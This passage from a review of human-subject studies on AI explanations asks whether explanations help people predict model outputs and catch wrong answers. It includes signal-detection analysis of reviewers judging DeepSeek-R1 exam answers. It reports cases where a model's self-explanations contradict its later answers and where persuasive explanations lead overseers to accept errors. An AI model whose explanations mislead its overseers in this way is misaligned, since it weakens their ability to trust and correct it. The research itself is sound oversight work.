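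In one of the failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive but rated the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After seeing explanations, participants predicted the negative rating correctly in only 7 of 13 responses. Anchor had given the word "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive output, but the edit removed that word, so the rule gave no basis for predicting the new output. The edited sentence is also unnatural, which is a common problem with automatic edits to text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has since applied the counterfactual design to a language model's explanations of its own answers.

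Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict how well they did. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. Composite explanations had the second-highest average rating for tabular data but almost no effect on accuracy there. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that these intervals don't rule out a link, but the results suggest that the highest-rated explanation may not be the one that helps most.

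### Saliency maps and faithfulness metrics

Colin and colleagues ran a larger test of six kinds of saliency map on image classifiers. They collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three pairs of categories. Each person saw only one kind of map, or none, which avoided the practice problem. Participants went through three rounds of five training images and seven test images, and could look back at the training images while predicting, so the test depended less on memory than Hase and Bansal's. A control group saw heatmaps computed from the image without using the classifier, in case seeing any heatmap made people pay more attention.

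The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and the second sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart. The third, a standard image classifier, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky/wolf and fox tasks, the researchers balanced correct and incorrect outputs. The table gives utility, with an asterisk where a method did significantly better than no explanation.

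| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control, ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| *Average accuracy without a heatmap* | *62%* | *75%* | *60%* |

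The husky result is encouraging for correcting models, because participants learned the classifier's faulty rule well enough to apply it to new pictures. With Grad-CAM, they predicted about 82% of the outputs, on a test where naming the animal would score 50%. No heatmap helped with the foxes, which Colin and colleagues chose to study how people understand a classifier's failures.

One possible reason is that a heatmap shows which regions of an image affect the classifier's output, but not which features of those regions matter. Snow is easy to name once a heatmap highlights it, but a highlight on a fox's ears does not show whether their width, shape or colour matters. In support of this, Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in both categories. This is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only three pairs of categories, which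 differ in many other ways.

They also checked whether a standard faithfulness metric could replace the human test. The metric, Deletion, removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's score for its chosen category falls. A larger fall counts as greater faithfulness. Methods that did well on Deletion were no more useful to participants, and if anything were slightly less useful. The Saliency method tied for the lowest utility on huskies and for the highest on leaves, so no single ranking of methods would have been right for both.

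Faithfulness still matters, because the less correct heatmaps in the study by Baer and colleagues made prediction worse. But Deletion only estimates faithfulness, and critics have noted that its results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. A badly wrong explanation can harm prediction even if Deletion scores don't show which of six real methods will help.

### Results since 2025

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the image test with 465 participants. Their method draws boxes around image regions that support the features behind a classifier's output, after checking that blurring a region switches the feature off. They replaced the leaves, which were no longer available, with otters and beavers. Their explanations beat two earlier methods of the same general kind on huskies and wolves and on otters and beavers. Compared with no explanation, the gain was significant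 for huskies and wolves (utility 1.25) but not for otters and beavers (1.10, *p* = .16). For the foxes, utility was 0.98, and again no method beat the baseline.

Without explanations, Geng and colleagues' participants predicted about 89% of outputs for otters and beavers and 86% for foxes, where Colin and colleagues had found 60%. Geng and colleagues showed more training images in the later rounds, which may account for part of the difference. The classifier may also have been right on most of the test images, so that people could score well by naming the animal. The 89% baseline left little room for improvement, and the 18 people who saw the new explanations of otters and beavers got 98% right.

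For tabular data, the 2026 results are more favourable to explanations than those from 2020. *CoAX* participants who trained with explanations generally predicted better than those who never saw any, even once the explanations were hidden, though the details varied by dataset. This fits Hase and Bansal's result for LIME, which used the same income data as one of the three *CoAX* datasets. The study's conditions also made it easier for explanations to help. Each input had only five features, participants had to make a prediction for every training example before seeing the answer, and the researchers excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check.

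*Rules or Weights?* found that the best form of explanation depends on the data. Its 340 participants predicted a model's output best with feature weights on wine-quality data, where the features had roughly linear effects, and with a decision tree on the less linear mushroom data. When they had to work from memory, they predicted significantly less accurately with the decision tree but not with the weights. Hiding the explanation stops people from copying the answer, but it also puts the decision tree at a disadvantage that wouldn't exist for an overseer who can see the tree.

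## Predicting how the output changes when the input changes

In a counterfactual simulation test, participants see a model's output for one input and predict its output after a change to that input. To answer reliably, they have to know which features the output depends on, which forward simulation doesn't always require. In the loan example, suppose nearly all high earners have small debts. Someone who wrongly thinks the model uses only debt would still predict most real applications correctly, because income and debt usually favor the same decision. Changing one feature while holding the other fixed can reveal this mistake.

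The test is also easier in another way, because participants already know one output and many changes don't affect it. Someone who knows nothing about the model can therefore often be right by repeating the original answer. The table compares this strategy with the banker's and the clerk's predictions for applicant A, who earns 60,000 and pays 5,000 a year on debts. The banker assumes that the model lends as she would, and the clerk knows its income rule.

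| Change to applicant A | Model's new decision | Repeating the first decision | Banker's prediction | Clerk's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income falls to 50,000 | approve | right | right | right |
| Income falls to 30,000 | refuse | wrong | right | right |
| Income falls to 38,000 | refuse | wrong | wrong | right |
| Debt payments rise to 40,000 | approve | right | wrong | right |

The banker would get full marks on a test built from the first two changes, although she doesn't know the rule. If the test used the first and last changes, so would someone who only repeats the model's original decision. Only the last two changes distinguish the clerk from the banker, and the model's decision is wrong after both. So an experimenter needs some changes that alter the output, some that don't (Hase and Bansal used equal numbers), and some that cause the model to make a mistake.

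### Three tasks with the same rules

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how much harder counterfactual questions are than simpler ones. Participants worked with decision sets, which are models made of if-then rules. The researchers handwrote rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables for an alien that is grumpy on a rainy day.

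Participants kept the rules on screen throughout and did three tasks:

- **Simulation:** given three observations about an alien, choose a meal or medicine that the rules would recommend.
- **Verification:** given the observations and a suggested meal or medicine, decide whether it fits the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** given all of this and a replacement for one observation, decide whether the answer to the verification question would change.

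Verification looks like error detection, but the rules define what suits the alien. There is no separate right answer that they could get wrong.

The researchers ran six online experiments with 150 recruits each. They excluded more than half, mostly for failing practice questions, which left 367 across the six experiments. Each experiment varied one kind of complexity: the size of the rule set, the number of new concepts defined in it, or how often the observed features appeared in the rules. The table compares the other two tasks with simulation. The last column gives the published regression coefficients as odds ratios, so 0.24 means that the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter of those for simulation.

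| Experiment | Extra seconds, verification | Extra seconds, counterfactual | Extra difficulty on a 5-point scale, counterfactual | Odds of a correct answer, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, medicine | 10.5 | 21.0 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Size, recipes | 4.1 | 13.7 | 1.04 | 0.18 |
| New concepts, medicine | 16.3 | 8.6 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| New concepts, recipes | 15.4 | 19.9 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Repeated terms, medicine | 13.0 | 20.3 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
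| Repeated terms, recipes | 13.7 | 16.6 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

Participants found the counterfactual questions harder in every experiment. They also answered them more slowly and less accurately, although in the medicine experiment on new concepts neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lower accuracy is striking because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no counterfactual questions right but would rarely produce a correct meal in the simulation task.

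The task is difficult partly because participants have to work through the rules twice, once for the original observations and once for the changed ones, and then compare the results. The researchers also left out easy changes. According to their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the replacement always made a different rule apply, and they balanced the answers so that participants could not do well by always choosing "no change".

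New concepts slowed people down most, at about six seconds each, while an extra rule added about one second and repeated terms had no clear effect. This ranking was much the same for all three tasks, so Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers could get the same results with less effort by using the simulation task alone. That may be fair when the goal is to choose between two ways of writing a rule set. But a person who passes the simulation task may not pass the counterfactual one, and the odds in the table suggest that many would not.

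These participants also had a complete and accurate copy of the model in front of them, so the experiments measured whether they could apply rules, not infer them. People who oversee a neural network usually have to infer what it does from outputs and partial explanations. Lage and colleagues leave connecting their tasks to practical ones, such as finding errors, for future work.

### What a written explanation implies

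When a language model explains an answer in ordinary sentences, the explanation often implies how it would answer other questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) based two measures on this kind of inference.

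The first step is to collect changed questions and keep only those for which the explanation implies an answer. Call this set *C*. *Precision* is the share of these questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer:

precision = (1/|*C*|) Σ 1[*m̂(x′)* = *m(x′)*]

*Generality* is how varied the questions in *C* are, where *s* is a measure of how similar two questions are:

generality = 1 − (average of *s(x′, x″)* over all pairs of questions in *C*)

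The eagle explanation could be tested with the questions "Can penguins fly?", "Can ostriches fly?", "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can bats fly?" The bat question is excluded because bats aren't birds, so the explanation implies nothing about them. The reader expects "yes" to the other three. If the model answers "yes" only for sparrows, precision is 1/3. One similarity measure the researchers used is the share of distinct words that two questions have in common, ignoring common words such as "can". Each pair of the remaining questions contains three distinct words and shares only "fly", so every similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3. Adding a question about whether a robin could cross a river without a bridge would raise generality, since it shares none of these words.

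Precision measures how well an explanation matches the model's behavior, so it doesn't depend on whether either is correct. In the example, the model answers all three bird questions correctly and its explanation is false. If it had answered "yes" to all three, the same false explanation would have perfect precision, and the model would be wrong about penguins and ostriches. The explanation would be useful in this second case to someone who wants to correct the model, because a reader who knows about penguins could predict the mistake from it.

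Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, leading language models in 2023, on two tasks. In the first, the models answered yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, which require combining several facts. In the second, they judged which of two replies to a post people would prefer. Language models wrote the changed questions, ten per explanation for the first task and six for the second.

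People disagree about what an explanation implies. If a model compares the lifespans of monkeys and humans to say which lives longer, some readers infer that it will correctly answer the same question about turtles and sharks in the same way, while others infer nothing about that case. To reduce this disagreement, the researchers gave annotators an exam and told them to decide whether the explanation logically implied an answer, using their own general knowledge only to fill gaps. The annotators still agreed only moderately on StrategyQA, and less on the preference task.

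Precision on StrategyQA ranged from 77% to 84%, so about one in five of the readers' expectations was wrong. Guessing would have matched half the time. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision on the preference task was 85–93%, but GPT-4 replaced the human readers in that test. Whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards made no clear difference on either task.

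Other annotators rated the explanations for plausibility, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent they were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (.01 to .02). The researchers infer that training a model to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more useful for predicting its outputs. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because each explanation's precision was calculated from only about six usable questions, and such a coarse score weakens any correlation. Still, annotators agreed with one another about plausibility well enough (.39) that random ratings can't fully explain the low correlation.

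Open-ended outputs need a different score, because nobody can predict a summary word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), the reader's expectation is a set of possible outputs, and a prediction succeeds if the actual output is in that set. The method estimates this by checking whether the output contains pieces of information that the reader would expect. A vague expectation is easy to satisfy, so the method counts only questions for which the explanation narrows the possibilities considerably.

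### Predicting GPT-4 with and without its explanations

Readers in the StrategyQA study always had the explanation, so the study's precision scores don't show how much the explanation helped. Many of the changed questions may have been predictable without it. Hong and Roth added a comparison without explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, where 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed StrategyQA questions.

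In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed question, and wrote down how they arrived at their prediction. They had to choose "yes" or "no" even if they had no idea. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The instructions stressed that they should predict the model's answer, not give their own.

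The researchers selected 50 questions and changed each in seven ways. Three language models each wrote one new version. The other four versions came from fixed kinds of edit, some of which a language model carried out:

- **Added context** supplies a relevant fact, as in "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?"
- **Word substitution** replaces the key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car".
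- **Changed quantity** turns "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"
- **Changed assumption** introduces an unreal condition meant to reverse the answer, such as a much higher sea level in a question about whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the sea.

The table's second column gives the share of changed questions on which the model's answer differed from its original one. It covers all of the study's questions, not just the 50 that people saw.

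| How the question changed | Model's answer changed (full set) | Human accuracy without explanation | Human accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | 35% | 76% | 82% |
| Changed quantity | 40% | 82% | 84% |
| Word substitution | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| Changed assumption | 53% | 36% | 40% |
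| *Overall* | | *61.4%* | *63.4%* |

The kind of change affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% across kinds of change, while explanations added 2 points overall and at most 6 for any one kind. People did best where the model's answer usually stayed the same, as one would expect if they often repeated the original answer, and some wrote that they had. People would therefore seem to predict GPT-4 well in an experiment that used only the first three kinds of change, but no better than guessing in one that used only the last four.

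Letting a language model write the test questions is risky. The models were told to write follow-up questions whose answers they could confidently guess from the original answer, but people predicted the answers to only about half of these questions.

The overall gain of 2 points is small enough to be due to chance. It could also be due to practice, because participants answered the same questions twice and the study describes no comparison group that did so without seeing explanations. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on the five-point scale.

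Participants' written justifications suggest that explanations helped when they contained a fact that answered the changed question. Participants struggled when the change introduced a condition that the explanation didn't mention. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to a wrong prediction. One person predicted that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, because the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

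Hong and Roth also gave the test to language models, which they call judges. Averaged over question types, explanations raised the stronger judge's accuracy by about 15 points and the weaker judge's by about 31. These gains look much larger than the human gain of 2 points, but the judges could decline to guess, and each refusal counted as an error. For example, when GPT-4 had written both the explanations and the changed questions, step-by-step explanations raised the stronger judge's accuracy from 66% to 81%. Most of that improvement came from attempting more questions. The share it attempted rose from 77% to 92%, while its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 86% to 88%.

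The study also measured *anchoring*, the share of predictions that repeat the model's original answer, but only for the judges. When given explanations of GPT-4's answers, the stronger judge repeated the original answer less often for every kind of question, by 2 to 10 percentage points, and by up to 30 points when that answer was wrong. Hong and Roth take this as a sign that explanations help correct wrong answers.

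However, anchoring less doesn't necessarily make a judge's predictions better. A model that has a fact wrong may well repeat its mistake on a related question, so the correct prediction would be the same wrong answer. A judge that abandons the wrong answer may have started answering the question instead of predicting the model's answer. To check for this, the experimenters would need to report how often the model also abandoned its first answer on those questions.

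### Which step in the reasoning mattered

Many newer language models generate a long passage of reasoning before their answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell how one sentence in such a passage affects a later one. Here the changed input is the model's own reasoning. The researchers deleted a single earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model generate the later sentence again. If *q* is the question and *s₁*, …, *sₜ₋₁* are the sentences so far, then sentence *s_c* influences the next sentence when

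*m(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)* and *m(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without s_c)* differ in meaning.

The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on school arithmetic problems that both solved correctly. Random sampling was turned off so that only the deletion could alter the result, and another language model was used to judge whether the meaning had changed.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each, they saw the problem and the reasoning up to a target sentence, and picked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint, they also saw how the target sentence would have begun without the influential sentence. Participants got 29% right, where guessing would give 25%, and the best participant got 48%. Neither a technical education nor spending longer on a question made a difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an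 answer, but those answers were right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

People were also more accurate for DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than for Qwen3 (21%). The Qwen3 figure is below chance, so something led people to the wrong sentences on those questions, and they weren't merely guessing.

One of the questions suggests what that might be. A runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One candidate restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Another is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The second is the correct choice, though most readers would probably pick the first because it contains the information in the target sentence. When the researchers deleted the restatement, the figure was still in the problem, so the model could still produce the target sentence. Deleting the filler phrase led the model to write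 something different.

The low score is therefore less damning than it sounds. When a fact appears in two places, deleting one copy at a time will make neither look influential, although the model may use both. A deletion can also change the text that follows without changing the conclusion. In another question, deleting the influential sentence made the model start working out 25% of 16 with decimals instead of dividing by four. The experiment is good evidence that readers can't tell which sentence influences the text that follows. It is weaker evidence that they can't follow the solution, and it doesn't test whether they would spot an arithmetic mistake, since the models made none in these problems. Levy and colleagues' result is still a reason for caution when editing a model's reasoning to change its answer, because the sentence that looks responsible may have no effect.

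### Replacing the participant with a model

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using models as participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) introduced SimEvals, a method that trains a machine learning model on the information a human participant would receive, including the explanations, and has it answer the test questions. The model's accuracy indicates how much that information reveals about the answers. The method is meant for screening explanations before a user study. If the model can't extract anything useful from an explanation, people may not be able to either. Success is harder to interpret, because the model can pick up patterns that a person would never notice.

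Most recent work uses a general language model as the simulator and gives it the test in a prompt. Chen, Zhong and colleagues checked this approach by comparing GPT-4 with their human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, kappa was .49 between GPT-4 and people and .50 among people. On the preference task, the figures were .30 and .27. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, though agreement was not high in either task.

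Hong and Roth's volunteers were much less like the models. The judge's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, this would give a kappa of only about .2. The most likely reason for the difference is the instructions. The annotators had passed an exam and were applying a rule about logical implication, while the volunteers could reason however they liked. A language model may be able to imitate the annotators without being much of a guide to the volunteers, who are more like the overseers of real systems.

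A language model used as the simulator also has its own knowledge of the task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examined this in forward simulation, using text classifiers such as one that identifies a person's occupation from a biography. The researchers balanced the classifier's right and wrong outputs, so that a simulator giving the correct label every time would score 50%. On several datasets, a simulator given the class names but no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs scored above 70%. To score 70%, it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

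This undermines test balancing, a safeguard that works better with people. A simulator can still score well on a balanced test by making the same mistakes as the classifier, perhaps because some texts are ambiguous or some of the "correct" labels are wrong. A high score here is therefore not evidence that the simulator learned anything about the classifier.

Adding explanations changed the simulators' predictions very little. Three of the four language models improved slightly. Telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations of very different quality could also get the same score. For one group of medical occupations, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "board-certified", while another gave words such as "scholarship" and "professor", but simulators did equally well with both. The researchers don't conclude that simulators ignore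 explanations entirely. The clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the simulator's own knowledge helped less.

Hiding the class names creates a new problem, because a simulator that has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1" must learn from the examples and explanations what the labels mean. The researchers tried an empty explanation that just named the predicted class, such as "surgeon". This explanation beat every real explanation method they tested, because it let the simulator work out that "Class 0" meant surgeons and then classify the texts itself. They recommend including such an empty explanation in any test with hidden names, and oversampling the classifier's errors.

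Another control is to swap explanations between models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a language model as a judge to predict how three smaller models would answer questions about short passages. Each explanation concerned the model's answer to one question, and the judge predicted its answer to another question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning from the Llama model raised the judge's exact-match rate for Llama's answers by 24.0 percentage points. When the judge used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the average gain was 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit didn't depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted.

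In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which was enough to predict that the model would decline to say when this office was founded. But this fact is about the passage, and a judge that had read the passage more carefully would not have needed it. In the terms used for the loan model, much of the gain came from knowing *y(x)* better, and the rest perhaps from knowing *m(x)*.

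Step-by-step reasoning also helped far more in this study than explanations written after the answer, which raised exact matches by only 3 to 4 points. Neither of the StrategyQA studies found such a difference. This may be because a second question about the same passage often depends on facts that the step-by-step reasoning already includes, whereas a changed StrategyQA question can depend on facts from anywhere.

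With controls like these, a score from a language model can show that an explanation contains information that helps predict outputs, and researchers can discard explanations that don't. The score doesn't measure whether people would notice that information or apply it correctly. It may also miss the harm done by a misleading explanation, because a simulator that can already do the task may ignore the explanation, while a person with no other source of knowledge may rely on it and answer incorrectly.

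## Spotting wrong outputs

Error-detection tests resemble an overseer's job more closely than simulation tests do. In the simplest kind, participants see a model's outputs, some of them wrong, and accept or reject each one.

A participant can fail in two ways, by accepting a wrong output (a missed error) or by rejecting a right one (a false alarm). Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. If half the outputs are wrong, a participant who accepts everything and one who rejects everything both score 50%. Neither is telling right outputs from wrong ones, but the first catches no errors and the second catches all of them.

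### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, gives each of these things its own score. Let *H* be the share of right outputs that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Discrimination is

*d′* = *z(H)* − *z(F)*

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(.50) = 0, *z*(.84) ≈ 1 and *z*(.16) ≈ −1. Response bias is

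*c* = −½ [*z(H)* + *z(F)*]

A negative *c* means that the person leans towards accepting, and a positive *c* means that they lean towards rejecting.

In the theory behind these formulas, each output gives the reviewer an impression of how right it looks. Right outputs look better on average than wrong ones, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reviewer accepts anything that looks better than some threshold. *d′* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and *c* describes where the threshold is.

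Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts 84% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, while a strict reviewer accepts 50% of right outputs and 16% of wrong ones. Both have a *d′* of about 1. The strict reviewer catches 84% of the errors and the lenient one catches 50%, but the strict reviewer also rejects half of the right outputs. A manager could make the lenient reviewer as strict as the other by asking them to be more suspicious, without teaching them anything about the task or the model.

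The best threshold for flagging a decision depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a bad loan costs the bank 10,000 and a needless second look costs 500, a reviewer should flag any decision with more than about a 5% chance of being wrong (500/10,500), so a strong bias towards flagging would be sensible. Better discrimination (a higher *d′*) involves no such trade-off, because it lets a reviewer catch more errors at the same rate of false alarms.

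### Five ways to explain an exam answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't check for themselves. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

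Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, of which four were right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the software drew the other four at random. Participants first said whether they could solve the problem, then saw the model's answer and judged it. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

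- **No explanation:** the problem and the answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that DeepSeek-R1 generated before its answer.
- **Summary:** a short version of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer is right, written by another model, DeepSeek-V3.
- **Two-sided explanation:** DeepSeek-V3's reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

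The last two columns of the table are arithmetic from the published acceptance rates. Palod and colleagues don't report *d′* or *c*.

| Condition | Right answers accepted, *H* | Wrong answers accepted, *F* | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
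| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different rates. They put accuracy at 60.4% for both traces and two-sided explanations, with traces catching about 45% of wrong answers, and they raise the *d′* for no explanation to 0.19.)

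Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They argue that only people given two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people given no explanation. This is inconsistent with their own figures, in which the summary group also did both. The trace group accepted far more of the right answers than the group without explanations, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. If traces were only persuasive, the trace group should have accepted more wrong answers too.

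*d′* was about the same for traces and two-sided explanations. Most of the difference between the two groups is bias, since people who saw traces accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. The difference still matters in practice, because the two-sided group caught 53% of the wrong answers and the trace group caught 46%. But showing people the trace and warning them that half the answers are wrong might achieve a similar gain with less effort.

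An example in the paper suggests how a two-sided explanation could raise doubt without helping a reader judge the answer. The model had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as treating an even function as odd or forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't show that the answer contained any of them. A reader who can't do the integral would learn only that it is easy to get wrong, which is equally true whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

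The significance tests support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion. The researchers used a regression that compared each condition with two-sided explanations:

| Compared with two-sided explanations | Odds of a correct judgment | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.72 (*p* = .032) | 1.39 (*p* = .156) |
| One-sided | 0.89 (*p* = .464) | 1.73 (*p* = .017) |
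| Summary | 0.88 (*p* = .420) | 1.17 (*p* = .474) |
| Reasoning trace | 1.01 (*p* = .933) | 1.40 (*p* = .139) |

There is some evidence that people accept more wrong answers when they read only the case in favour, and that two-sided explanations beat no explanation on accuracy, but these results are fragile. In the paper's simpler comparison of two-sided explanations with no explanation, accuracy is 7.3 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval, from −2.6 to +17.0, includes zero. The regression also doesn't compare traces with no explanation, which is necessary to support a claim about the effect of traces.

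Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. By a rough calculation, every *d′* in the first table therefore has a margin of error of about ±0.36. The results are too imprecise to rank the four kinds of explanation or to show whether the trace and two-sided groups differ in bias.

### Rated helpfulness and missed errors

After each judgment, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces. This is strange because the traces at least came from DeepSeek-R1, the model that answered, whereas DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards, with no access to how R1 had reached its answers.

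The paper reports accuracy and acceptance separately for explanations that people did and didn't find helpful. From those percentages one can work out how many of the wrong answers people accepted in each case:

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted, if rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted, if rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 83.0% | 60% | 50% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 71% | 18% |
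| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 84% | 22% |
| Two-sided | 72.4% | 45% | 50% |

Rating an explanation helpful was very strongly linked to accepting the answer when the explanation was a trace or a summary of one. People who saw traces missed 54 errors, and in 43 of those cases they had found the trace helpful. They also accepted 89% of right answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 53% when they didn't, so a "helpful" rating mostly went with a general readiness to accept answers. For two-sided explanations, the rating made almost no difference.

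Hase and Bansal found that ratings of explanations did not indicate how well people would predict a model's outputs. Here, people rated the one-sided explanations most helpful but missed the most errors when given them. A company that chose explanations by their helpfulness ratings would therefore pick the ones that were worst for spotting errors.

It isn't clear whether participants' opinions of the explanation influenced their judgments of the answer or the reverse. They rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have dismissed the reasoning because they had already decided the answer was wrong. Either way, a reviewer's report that a trace made sense gives little assurance that they would have noticed a mistake in it.

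### When errors are rare

In most experiments of this kind, a large share of the outputs is wrong, because rare errors would require very long tests. Real systems usually have to be much better than that before anyone deploys them. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer works with the two-sided explanations and keeps the acceptance rates from the experiment. The reviewer would flag:

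- 53.1% of the 20 wrong outputs, or about 11
- 32.3% of the 980 right outputs, or about 317

Only about 3% of the flags would mark real errors, so someone would have to check around 30 false alarms for each error found. Nine errors would still be missed.

If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the share of flags that are real errors is

(1 − *F*)*e* / [(1 − *F*)*e* + (1 − *H*)(1 − *e*)]

With *e* at 50%, as in the experiment, this comes to 62%. The reviewer's discrimination and bias are the same in both settings; only the number of correct outputs that could be wrongly flagged has changed.

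Other scores also change with the error rate. Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which was 40.9% for two-sided explanations. At an error rate of 2%, it would fall to 1.4%, which a reader might mistake for excellent judgment. Someone who accepted all 1,000 outputs would have false trust of 2% and be 98% accurate, while the careful reviewer would be 67% accurate. *H* and *F* are therefore more useful to report than any single percentage, because readers can combine them with their own system's error rate.

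After a few hundred false alarms, the reviewer would probably start flagging less than a third of all outputs, and would then catch fewer than 11 errors. To catch more errors with fewer false alarms, the reviewer would have to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Catching half of the 20 errors, with at most one false alarm for each error caught, would mean wrongly flagging only about 1% of the right outputs. That requires a *d′* of about 2.3, four times what any group achieved in the exam experiment.

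### Preferred explanations and bad directions

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) asked whether people get better at rejecting bad advice when given the kind of explanation they like. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each intersection, a driving agent suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the time, it suggested the opposite of the best direction. The explanation for a bad suggestion mentioned a feature, such as the weather, that participants had learned to treat as a sign of a mistake.

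In the first study, 30 people tried all three formats. They liked sentences best and decision trees least. They also accepted significantly fewer bad suggestions with sentences than with highlighted images. But an individual's preference for a format didn't predict how well they did with it. People who preferred highlighted images, for example, did no better with them than other people did.

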